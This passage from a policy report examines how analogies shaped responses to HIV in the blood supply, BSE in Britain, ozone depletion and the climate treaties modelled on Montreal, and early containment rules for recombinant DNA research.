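More than half of the 16,000 Americans with haemophilia caught HIV from blood products, as did over 12,000 people who received transfusions, according to the Institute of Medicine. Those figures include everyone infected through the blood supply, not just those infected because of the delay after January 1983. Many already had the virus by then, so no later policy could have prevented their infections, and nobody has a reliable count of the rest. Voluntary measures helped. In San Francisco, the share of donations with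 HIV peaked around 1983 and fell before a test was available, as more people at risk stopped giving blood.

For people with haemophilia, the comparison with hepatitis B also suggested a remedy. Manufacturers had been trying to kill hepatitis viruses by heating the concentrate, and the summary of the Atlanta meeting noted that this would presumably destroy other infectious agents too. The first heated product went on sale in March 1983. Few doctors adopted it, because it cost more and did not fully prevent hepatitis, and because they feared it might make patients' bodies reject the clotting protein. In September 1984, CDC and two manufacturers added large amounts of the AIDS virus to concentrate, heated it and found none left. By early 1985 hardly anyone used the unheated product, and that March blood banks began using a specific HIV test. A later study found no HIV infections among American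 haemophilia patients born from 1985 onwards.

### Why officials took BSE for scrapie

British officials made the opposite mistake with BSE, which they first acknowledged in November 1986. The disease made cattle stagger and die, and left their brains full of tiny holes, much as scrapie does to sheep. Both are transmissible spongiform encephalopathies, a family of fatal brain diseases that also includes Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in people. Farmers fed cattle on meal made from the remains of sheep and other animals, and scientists at the Ministry of Agriculture suspected that cattle had caught scrapie from it. They soon confirmed that feed was spreading the disease, but not that it had come from sheep.

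Comparing BSE to scrapie was reassuring. British sheep had had scrapie for more than two centuries, people had eaten them throughout, and nobody had found evidence that this caused CJD. The argument was that BSE was scrapie in cattle and that, since scrapie did not harm people who ate infected meat, BSE would not either.

The conclusion depended on the agent in cattle infecting the same range of species as the agent in sheep, and there were two reasons to doubt that it did. BSE might not have come from scrapie. Even if it had, an agent that moves into a new species can change which hosts it can infect. In *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, a critical history of the government's response, van Zwanenberg and Millstone write that experiments published in 1987 had already indicated that nobody could predict what a strain of scrapie would infect after such a jump. The scrapie theory also weakened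 the reassurance drawn from it, because it assumed that the agent had just crossed from sheep to cattle. A senior ministry official wrote in early 1988 that it "could cross another species gap".

Other people drew a less comforting conclusion from scrapie. In the mid-1970s the US Department of Agriculture decided to keep sheep and goats with the disease out of human and animal food, partly because of a possible link with CJD. In May 1988 a meeting that included senior British government advisers concluded that "by analogy (with scrapie and CJD) BSE may be transmissible to humans". The participants had given more weight to evidence that a disease of this family could infect people, and less to scrapie's record of not harming them.

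The analogy between BSE and scrapie was also much harder to check than the one between AIDS and hepatitis B. CDC had predicted new kinds of AIDS patient, and they appeared within months. The scrapie analogy implied that people would not catch BSE from beef, but these diseases can take many years to cause symptoms, so a lack of human cases in 1988 or 1990 was almost no evidence that beef was safe.

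### The Southwood Working Party and the precautions

The ministry did not tell the government's chief medical officer about BSE until March 1988, about 17 months after it learned of the disease. At his insistence, the government set up a small working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. Most visibly sick cattle were still being sold for people to eat. At its first meeting, on 20 June, the working party insisted that this stop and that farmers receive compensation.

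In its February 1989 report, the working party relied heavily on scrapie's record and judged the risk to people to be remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. It did not recommend keeping the brains of apparently healthy cattle out of ordinary food, although some of those animals would be carrying the disease. Southwood said in 1996 that he and his colleagues had thought such a ban "a no-goer" with the ministry, so the report that ministers presented as scientific advice also reflected a guess about what they would accept.

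The government nevertheless did more than a firm belief in the analogy would have required. By the end of 1989 it had banned feeding the remains of cattle and sheep to cattle, ordered sick animals destroyed, and banned brains, spinal cords and certain other offal from human food. Ministers introduced the offal ban partly because pet food makers were about to remove the same material from their products, and the ministers did not want to be upstaged. By one estimate, in the roughly 18 months before the offal ban took effect, people ate about 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway to showing symptoms.

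The ministry relied on scrapie to claim that beef was safe, but when it designed these controls it set the sheep disease aside where it suggested more expensive precautions. Studies of related diseases suggested that lymph nodes, nerves and livers could also be infectious. The ban left them out because abattoirs could not easily remove lymph nodes and nerves, and livers were valuable. It also exempted calves under six months old, which made sense only if cows did not pass BSE to their calves, although ewes were known to pass scrapie to their lambs.

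### How reassurance weakened the rules

In May 1990 the government's scientific advisers on BSE told officials that it would not be justified to say categorically that there was no risk to people. On 7 June the agriculture minister, John Gummer, told the House of Commons there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

Once ministers had said this, even cheap improvements became awkward to make. In 1990, environmental health officers pointed out that abattoirs were contaminating head meat by splitting the skull before removing the meat, and suggested reversing the order. Ministers were uneasy about the practice, but officials persuaded them not to change the rules, arguing that a change would "fuel debate" and lead to demands for controls on spinal cords and nerves. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that if the ministry had admitted to a small risk, it could have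 made such changes without contradicting itself. That seems right, although it would still have had to reassure foreign buyers.

The ministry had described the offal ban as scientifically unnecessary, so abattoirs had little reason to think it mattered. Inspectors who made unannounced visits in 1995 found 48% of the abattoirs breaking the regulations. A representative of the enforcement staff later said staff had been given the impression that the rules were "a bit of window dressing". Feed mills had a similar problem. They could still use cattle remains in pig and poultry feed, and for about six years some of this material got into cattle feed and prolonged the epidemic.

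### Cats, and then people

The best early evidence against the analogy came from pets. In May 1990 vets reported a spongiform brain disease in a domestic cat, and more cases followed. Cats do not catch scrapie, but they could evidently catch BSE from food. This did not show that people could catch it too, but it contradicted the assumption behind the whole argument for safety, that BSE and scrapie could infect the same species.

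The cat cases should have made the government reconsider the scrapie analogy, but it had not decided in advance what evidence would require that. Gummer's statement to Parliament came a month after the first cat case. The ministry was also slow to test the theory directly. It could have fed cattle scrapie-infected material to see whether they developed BSE, but that experiment did not begin until 1996.

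In 1995 doctors began to find an unusual form of CJD in exceptionally young patients. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that its advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. Laboratory studies over the next two years found that the new disease, now called variant CJD, closely matched BSE and differed from scrapie and ordinary CJD. The European Union banned British beef exports, and the government expected to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis between 1996 and 2001. In early 1988, compensating farmers for every sick animal recorded up to then would have cost about £1.5 million.

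### The Phillips Inquiry

A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, took evidence from more than 600 witnesses and published its report in October 2000. It found that the government had generally chosen sensible measures but had often introduced them late and enforced them badly. It described an approach to public information "whose object was sedation". It also concluded that ministers and officials had sincerely believed the risk was remote and had not favoured farmers over consumers. The inquiry thought BSE was more likely to have come from a new source in the 1970s, possibly a mutation in a single animal, than from ordinary scrapie, but its origin is still unsettled.

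Van Zwanenberg and Millstone reject the finding about farmers. The ministry was responsible for promoting the food industry as well as for food safety, and they think it put sales first. Some decisions support this view. When officials recommended slaughter and compensation in February 1988, the minister, John MacGregor, refused. His private secretary recorded the reasons as cost, exports and an awkward precedent with sugar beet growers, none of which depended on the analogy with scrapie. But Southwood and his colleagues had no stake in beef sales, and they also judged the risk to be remote. The analogy probably had some influence of its own on the scientists, while ministers mostly used it as a convenient reason not to spend money.

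In 1999 the possible number of future variant CJD cases ranged from about a hundred to a million. By the mid-2020s Britain's CJD surveillance unit had counted 178 variant CJD deaths, or roughly one for every 330,000 people in the country. "Remote" was therefore a reasonable description of the average person's risk, but in 1989 nobody could have learned that from scrapie's record, which suggested there would be no deaths. The toll might have been higher without the offal ban, which the ministry had called unnecessary.

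## The ozone layer, and the ozone treaty as a model for climate

In 1974, two chemists warned that industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer. Unlike officials who later faced AIDS and BSE, those who heard this warning had no earlier disease or disaster to judge the danger by. The public debate relied instead on everyday images of a shield, a spray can and, after 1985, a hole. In 1987, governments agreed to control the gases, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The treaty was so successful that governments used it as a model when they turned to climate change.

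### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 km up, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and as solvents. They don't burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, which made them safe for household use. Because they react with so little, they also last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere.

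Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, worked out in 1974 what would happen there. Ultraviolet radiation breaks up the CFC and frees a chlorine atom, which then reacts twice:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on to a free oxygen atom and comes out unchanged. It can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction takes it out of this cycle. Molina and Rowland's calculation was based on laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

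Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica because of a process that the early forecasts left out. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over the continent, which allows clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert harmless chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone once sunlight returns in spring.

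### The shield and the spray can

The comparison with a shield was accurate in that ozone does block ultraviolet radiation. Scientists in the 1970s estimated that each 1% loss of ozone would let through about 2% more of the kind that causes skin cancer. The comparison helped people understand what they stood to lose, but not how fast or where they might lose it.

Damage to the ozone layer was already a familiar concern. In 1971, opponents of supersonic airliners had warned that exhaust gases would thin the ozone layer and cause skin cancer. Congress cancelled the American airliner that year, mostly over cost and noise, but the government still funded research into the stratosphere. Officials therefore had scientists and computer models ready when the CFC warning came.

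Cutting CFC use looked cheap in the mid-1970s because spray cans accounted for at least half of American use, and much of that was deodorant and hairspray, which people could easily do without. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) notes that consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half after the warnings about the ozone layer. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential sprays.

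It is hard to say how much of this was due to the image. Manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon propellants, which were cheaper, or sell roll-ons and pumps. The belief that sprays were frivolous and the supply of cheap alternatives were both reasons for the same policy. Comparing sprays with refrigerators doesn't separate the two reasons, because people thought refrigerators were essential and there was also no good replacement for the CFCs in them.

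Western Europe is a better test. Spray deodorants were just as dispensable there, and the same substitute propellants were available. But in 1980 the European Community asked for only a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in sprays and a cap on production capacity. European producers exported a lot of CFCs, and the British and French governments defended those producers. So the image and the substitutes were not enough to produce a ban where the industry had more to lose and the public was less alarmed.

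The focus on spray cans probably did some harm as well. Many Americans assumed that the 1978 ban had dealt with the problem, although CFC use in foams, cooling and electronics kept growing. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980 but later abandoned the proposal. By the mid-1980s, world CFC production was back near its 1974 peak.

### Forecasts that fell as the danger grew

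Official forecasts also made the problem look less urgent. The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions continued at about the same rate:

| Year of report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The forecasts in the table changed because chemists kept remeasuring reaction rates, not because the ozone layer itself changed. In 1977, for example, they found that one important reaction ran far faster than they had assumed, which raised the forecast. Later measurements of other reactions lowered it.

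Although the models' estimates varied, most treated the atmosphere as a single average column of air and included only reactions between gases. They therefore predicted a slow, fairly even thinning over about a century, with the largest losses around 40 km up. This prediction matched the image of a shield wearing thin, but it came from these simplifications, and the image at most made it easier to accept.

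In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone measurements from Halley, a research station on the Antarctic coast. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units; 100 units would form a layer 1 mm thick if all the ozone overhead were compressed at ordinary temperature and pressure (NOAA). Halley's October average fell from about 300 units in the 1960s, or 3 mm, to below 200 by 1984. A year before the paper appeared, the forecast was a loss of 2% to 4% over a century. Ozone over Halley had fallen by more than a third within about a decade.

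The models had not predicted where ozone would be lost, in which season, at what height or how fast. Even a correct forecast of the global average would not have helped much, because anyone watching only for a small change in that average would have missed the largest loss on record. If the ozone hole covers 20 million of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, and 40% of the ozone in it disappears for two months a year, the annual global average falls by less than 0.3%.

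A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had reported unusually low ozone over another Antarctic station in 1984, but the report drew little attention. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software flagged readings below 180 units as suspect, and the team was still checking whether they were real.

Officials in 1984 could not have known about the reactions on polar stratospheric clouds, but they had good reason to distrust the latest estimate of ozone loss, because the central estimate had more than doubled in three years and then fallen by more than three quarters in the next five. Instead, interest in regulation faded as the estimate fell, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had stopped most of its work on substitutes by the early 1980s. Nobody had specified an observation, such as a particular drop in ozone at any one station, that would require the modellers to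 re-examine their assumptions.

### What the "hole" changed

The ozone hole is a region where the layer is unusually thin. Even in 2026, a bad year, the lowest reading at the South Pole was 105 Dobson units, or about a millimetre of ozone. The British paper did not use the word "hole", but the word caught on within months, helped by satellite maps that showed a dark patch with a clear edge. A hole suggests damage that has already happened, unlike a forecast of a 3% loss of ozone by the late twenty-first century.

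The order of events only partly supports the idea that the ozone hole led to the treaty. The treaty came two years after the British paper on the hole, but governments had adopted the first ozone convention in March 1985, two months before that paper. During the talks on binding cuts, scientists still disagreed about the cause of the hole, and some blamed air movements or the solar cycle. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the delegates had set the hole aside for that reason. Their case for cuts relied on the old models, run assuming that CFC use would keep growing.

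Research flights from Chile into the hole in August and September 1987 provided the decisive evidence, showing that ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. NASA announced the results two weeks after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, so the hole could not have served as proof in the negotiations. Delegates who had seen the maps were probably still influenced by them.

In September 1986 an association of American CFC producers and users endorsed international limits. A lawsuit was pushing the EPA towards new domestic rules, and American companies preferred rules that also bound their European competitors. DuPont said that year that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

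DuPont's later change of policy is a fairly clean test of whether the image of a hole or the measurements of ozone loss had more influence. On 4 March 1988, when the hole had been in the news for more than two years, DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March a panel of over 100 scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company also expected to sell the replacements, so the measurements were not its only reason, but they explain the timing much better than the image does.

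### The treaty form

The ozone agreement has two parts. A framework convention sets a general aim, arranges research and regular meetings, and requires little else. Protocols under the convention contain the binding obligations, which governments can negotiate when they are ready.

European governments had used this form in the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which dealt mainly with acid rain. The convention set no specific cuts, but a 1985 protocol required the countries that joined it to reduce sulphur emissions by 30%. Nordic countries had pushed hard for the acid rain convention and were also among the first to propose one for ozone. The form could also have come from the UN Environment Programme, which ran the ozone talks and had sponsored a similar convention with protocols for the Mediterranean in 1976.

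According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, a UN conference adopted a plan of action on ozone in 1977, and treaty talks began in 1981. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 called for cooperation on monitoring, research and data, but imposed no cuts.

Negotiators in Vienna had tried and failed to add a protocol, partly because each side proposed its own domestic rules as the model. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted other countries to ban CFCs in non-essential sprays. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which would have left its half-idle factories room to grow. Each proposal would have cost its sponsors little and the other side a lot.

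### What made the Montreal Protocol work

The protocol signed on 16 September 1987 limited each country's total use of CFCs and let the country decide which products to change. Industrial countries had to return to their 1986 level of CFC use by 1989, cut it by 20% by 1993 and halve it by 1998. The treaty weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so ten tonnes of CFC-113, a solvent, counted as eight tonnes of CFC-11. A country could make the cheapest cuts first and keep the uses that were hardest to replace.

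Staying out of the treaty was expensive because members could not buy CFCs from non-members and, later, could not sell to them. A non-member's market therefore shrank each time another country joined. Developing countries that used few CFCs had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 richer members set up a fund to pay those countries' additional costs of complying, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

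The members can also tighten the treaty as they learn more. Expert panels review the science, the effects and the available technology at least every four years. If the members can't agree by consensus to speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority can do it. The decision binds even the countries that voted against it, and needs no new ratification. In practice the members have settled such changes by consensus, but a country that wants to hold out knows it could be outvoted.

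This mattered because the original cuts were too small. The EPA had calculated that even holding atmospheric chlorine at its existing level would require a cut of about 85%. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. The treaty's designers had not known how large the danger was, but they had made the original cuts fairly easy to revise.

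### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to its administrative office, the Ozone Secretariat. The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) from the World Meteorological Organization, which sponsors the assessments. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

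The size of the ozone hole in any single year is a poor measure of recovery, because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong polar vortex enlarged the area of cold air. NOAA reports that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels, and it still expects recovery later this century.

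The ozone layer may recover later than that. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5% of this material would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that these emissions are now delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the emissions and space debris could delay it by up to a decade.

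The replacement chemicals included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do very little harm to ozone, but many of them are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali and agreed to amend it to cut HFCs as well.

### Mistaking one problem for the other

Ozone loss and global warming both involve invisible gases, the upper air and UN conferences. CFCs, which destroy ozone, also trap heat. But the two problems have different main causes. Most warming comes from carbon dioxide, not from extra sunlight passing through a thinner ozone layer. The word "hole" makes the two easy to confuse, because people can picture sunshine coming through it and warming the planet.

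According to Sunstein, ozone loss and climate change look so alike that many Americans cannot tell them apart. Surveys support this, though the result depends on how researchers ask. In *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (2010), Reynolds and colleagues compared well-educated people in Pittsburgh in 1992 and 2009. The 1992 group often confused the two problems, but the 2009 group rarely mentioned ozone when asked to name causes of warming. In a 2010 national survey, *Americans' Knowledge of Climate Change*, Leiserowitz and colleagues at Yale instead gave people a list of possible causes, and large majorities accepted the ozone hole and spray cans as causes of warming.

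By then, American spray cans had been almost free of CFCs for three decades, but many people in the Yale survey still thought that banning the cans would reduce warming. They had applied both the cause of ozone loss and its remedy to climate change. The survey doesn't show whether this made anyone less willing to support cuts in fossil fuels.

### Kyoto as a borrowed treaty

Climate negotiators knew the difference between the two problems, but they followed a similar legal path. The UN climate convention of 1992 was a framework agreement with no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then required industrial countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Like the Montreal Protocol, it measured cuts from a base year, combined several gases in a weighted total and asked less of developing countries. It also let countries trade emission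 allowances.

Ten years later, in *The Wrong Trousers* (2007), the British-based policy scholars Prins and Rayner argued that this had been a mistake from the start. They wrote that Kyoto's designers had borrowed quickly from treaties on ozone, sulphur emissions and nuclear weapons. The designers could have taken national limits with deadlines from the ozone treaty, tradable permits from the American sulphur programme of 1990, and step-by-step reductions that the other side could verify from arms control.

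Prins and Rayner called those older problems "tame", meaning complicated but with a definite end that governments could reach. They called climate change "wicked" because it involves open and poorly understood systems, including how economies produce and use energy. For this report, the critical difference is that a government can order a few factories to stop making a chemical, but it has much less direct control over emissions that come from almost every part of the economy.

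Part of this distinction comes from hindsight. In 1985, Antarctic measurements had just shown that the ozone layer was also poorly understood. The claim about a definite end is stronger, because stopping production of a limited set of chemicals was an identifiable goal even while scientists argued about the atmosphere.

They also pointed out that the Montreal Protocol, by phasing out CFCs, may have limited warming more than Kyoto would have if every country had fully complied.

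### How alike were the two problems?

Sunstein accepts that ozone loss and climate change have much in common, since in both, emissions from many countries create a global risk and the present generation pays for controls that mostly benefit later ones. These similarities are good reasons to want an international agreement, but they don't show that countries will find it worthwhile to join one.

Sunstein compares the costs and benefits that American officials and economists expected each treaty to have for the United States. The first two rows of the table are general background, and the figures are the estimates Sunstein uses.

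| | Ozone and the Montreal Protocol | Climate and the Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | About 20 companies made most CFCs outside the communist countries | Almost everyone who burns coal, oil or gas, as well as farmers and loggers |
| Substitutes in the treaty year | On sale for spray cans, in development for many other uses | Expensive or immature for most uses |
| Expected cost to the US | $21 billion | $325 billion |
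| Expected benefit to the US | About $3.6 trillion | $12 billion |
| Who stood to gain most | Rich countries with many fair-skinned people, including the US | Mostly poorer and hotter countries |

On these figures, each dollar the United States spent under the ozone treaty would return about $170, mainly through avoided deaths from skin cancer, while a dollar spent under Kyoto would return about four cents. The American ozone cuts would have been worth many times what they cost even if no other country had made cuts, so the United States had little reason to wait for others. With climate change, each country gains most if the others make the cuts.

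Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, point out that Britain was reluctant to control CFCs but supported limits on greenhouse gases, the reverse of the American pattern. National interest can account for that too. Britain had a large CFC exporter to protect, and Prins and Rayner note that the country's carbon emissions were already falling because power stations had switched from coal to gas. A general British or American attitude to the environment would not explain why each country took different positions on the two issues.

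Magraw (2008), a lawyer who ran an environmental law centre, objected that cost-benefit analysis cannot be meaningfully applied to climate change and that Sunstein understated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. The first objection has force, because the $12 billion figure depends on a particular economic model, on how that model values damage decades away, and on treating Kyoto as the whole of climate policy when its supporters expected stricter agreements to follow. But Sunstein's explanation depends only on American politicians having believed that Kyoto was a bad bargain, and President Bush rejected it in 2001 largely on those grounds.

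The row on substitutes also needs qualifying, because many replacements for CFCs did not exist in 1987. Companies developed them because the treaty guaranteed a market. If governments had waited for substitutes before agreeing to controls, they might have waited a long time. Limits on carbon could be expected to encourage alternatives in the same way, but replacing most of the world's energy supply takes far longer than changing the fluid in refrigerators.

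### The case for Kyoto

Kyoto's defenders replied that Prins and Rayner had misdescribed the protocol. openDemocracy's *Still not time to ditch Kyoto* collects several responses. Clive Bates, a British policy analyst, argued that Kyoto set out what countries had to achieve and let them choose their own policies, so it was never a single scheme for creating a carbon market. He also thought the local, piecemeal measures Prins and Rayner preferred ignored free-riding, because people do little when they expect others to do nothing.

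Nick Mabey, who had been at the Kyoto talks, said that everyone there knew the agreement was a first step and had deliberately left China and India without binding caps. In *Kyoto*, a letter to *Nature*, the physicist Schellnhuber called Prins and Rayner "perfectly right and utterly wrong at the same time". He agreed with much of their criticism but thought that a global deal and local measures depended on each other.

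These replies are good evidence that the negotiators had not simply mistaken climate change for ozone loss, but they don't show that the first step led to further progress. Mabey predicted in 2007 that the next American administration would join an international agreement in 2009, but that year's Copenhagen summit ended without a binding treaty.

Some of Kyoto's worst faults had little to do with older treaties. Prins and Rayner themselves describe how Russia, Ukraine and Germany gained from the choice of 1990 as the base year, just before heavy industry in the former communist countries collapsed. The three countries could then sell or use credits for cuts that had already happened. This problem came from clever bargaining over the baseline. The Montreal Protocol had avoided it by choosing the year before it was signed.

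American domestic politics also mattered. In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new commitments or seriously harmed the American economy. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) faults the American government for trying to use international negotiations to drive domestic policy. With ozone, domestic regulation came first, as the United States had regulated spray cans nine years before it signed the Montreal Protocol.

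Kyoto also lacked several things that had made the ozone treaty work: a ban on trade with countries outside the treaty, a way for a majority to tighten the cuts, and a date by which developing countries would have to start reducing emissions. Leaving out the trade ban was unavoidable. A ban is manageable when it covers a few chemicals and the products that contain them, but nearly all traded goods take fossil fuel to make.

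The ozone precedent probably influenced the form of climate policy, since governments moved from a framework convention to dated national limits within five years. It is a weaker explanation for what went wrong, because high costs and the exemption for developing countries would have troubled the Senate whichever treaty the drafters had used as a model. The countries that remained fully in Kyoto met their targets for 2008 to 2012, some by buying credits, while emissions elsewhere kept growing.

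### What Paris changed

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, negotiators no longer set each country's emissions limit, which was the part of the ozone model that Prins and Rayner disliked most. Every country, rich or poor, writes its own pledge and must submit a new one every five years. Countries are legally required to submit pledges and report on progress, but not to reach their targets. Members also review their collective progress every five years. This resembles the regular reviews under the ozone treaty, but Paris members cannot outvote a country and make it do more.

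Prins and Rayner had advised governments to abandon universalism. The Paris Agreement goes only partway towards what they wanted, because it is still a universal agreement under the 1992 convention. It got developing countries to take part, but only by letting each country decide what to offer, and the United States has left it twice.

The need for consensus remains a serious obstacle to climate agreements. At the November 2026 climate talks in Antalya, the Turkish and Australian organisers proposed a pact that did not clearly refer to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), and the main agreement failed, although delegates adopted many smaller items. The EU now plans to propose changes to the consensus rule, according to a Financial Times report cited in Carbon Brief's *Daily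 Briefing* (2026).

Members of the ozone treaty had met in Kigali earlier the same month. They agreed on $695 million for the fund that helps developing countries comply, but not on new monitoring stations or measures against illegal trade.

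## Genetic engineering compared with germs, invading species and familiar food

Genetic engineering went through three analogies in about twenty years, and each brought in different experts and controls. In the 1970s scientists handled bacteria carrying foreign genes as dangerous germs and built laboratories to contain them. In the 1980s, when companies wanted to release engineered organisms outdoors, ecologists compared them with invading species, while many molecular biologists compared them with ordinary crops. In the 1990s food regulators compared engineered foods with the foods people already ate.

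### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *Escherichia coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because one of the agents in use might turn out to cause human cancer. Berg postponed the experiment.

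Some evidence already weighed against the worst fear. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, so many people had received the virus by accident. At a meeting in January 1973, virologists saw no sign of unusual cancer rates among several million of them, and no proof that any virus then used in laboratories caused cancer in people. They would have needed a fuller search to be sure.

A newly discovered enzyme soon made it easy to join DNA from almost any two sources. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The eleven signatories said they were acting on "potential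 rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, despite protests from many scientists.

### Asilomar and the containment rules

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed that most of it should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment, from minimal to high.

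The comparison with germs shows in the precautions, several of which were borrowed from existing work on disease agents. Microbiologists had designed the strictest type of laboratory, with its air locks, showers and filtered exhaust, for highly infectious agents. The organisers used the US government's existing classes of disease agents to rule out some experiments altogether. The working group on animal viruses, which arrived without the draft it was supposed to prepare, proposed that scientists simply follow the National Cancer Institute's rules for moderately risky tumour viruses.

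Even when an experiment involved no known germ, the participants considered whether the DNA might hide one. They put random fragments of mammalian DNA at the moderate level because it might contain unnoticed viruses that could infect people, and put most DNA from cold-blooded animals at the low level. If two bacteria already exchanged genes in nature, scientists could usually combine their DNA under minimal precautions. The rules therefore also reflected a more reassuring comparison, between genetic engineering and natural gene exchange.

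The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued its own guidelines in the summer of 1976. They were stricter than Asilomar's, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Talbot (1983) describes the guidelines' four levels of physical containment in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. P1, the lowest, was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 added an inward flow of air through the whole room. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Some AI companies have since borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels.

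The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant choosing a feeble host for the foreign DNA. This had no real counterpart in the control of germs, because a hospital cannot choose how hardy its patients' infections are. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had been growing since the 1920s. For riskier work, NIH required strains that scientists had weakened further, for example by making them sensitive to sunlight and bile. At the middle of the three containment levels, no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to preserve the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. If ten litres of dense culture escaped, at a billion cells per millilitre, up to 100,000 cells could still preserve it, which helps to explain why the Asilomar participants worried about large volumes.

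The germ comparison could lead to odd results. In 1978, as the journalist Stephen Hall recounts in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British centre for research on biological weapons. The scientists showered and changed on their way in and out to keep the gene from escaping, although everyone already carries it. The experiment failed because of contamination. A rival team at the new company Genentech succeeded that year with an insulin gene built from chemicals, which was subject to looser rules.

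### What the comparison with germs left out

Treating the danger as an escaped germ suggests consulting people who handle microbes and regulating laboratories. The Asilomar conference addressed little else. Its final statement said that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later, but it offered no rules for releasing organisms on purpose. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted that there were no ecologists with a global point of view. Even expertise on germs was limited. When the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked one panel which of its members had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, they admitted they had too little experience.

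The agenda also left out commerce. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method of gene cloning, signed the 1974 letter. Stanford applied for a patent on their method that November. The NIH rules had the same gap. The original version bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies adopted it, but Congress passed none of the 16 bills on recombinant DNA that it considered in 1977, so private companies complied only if they chose to or if a state or city required it.

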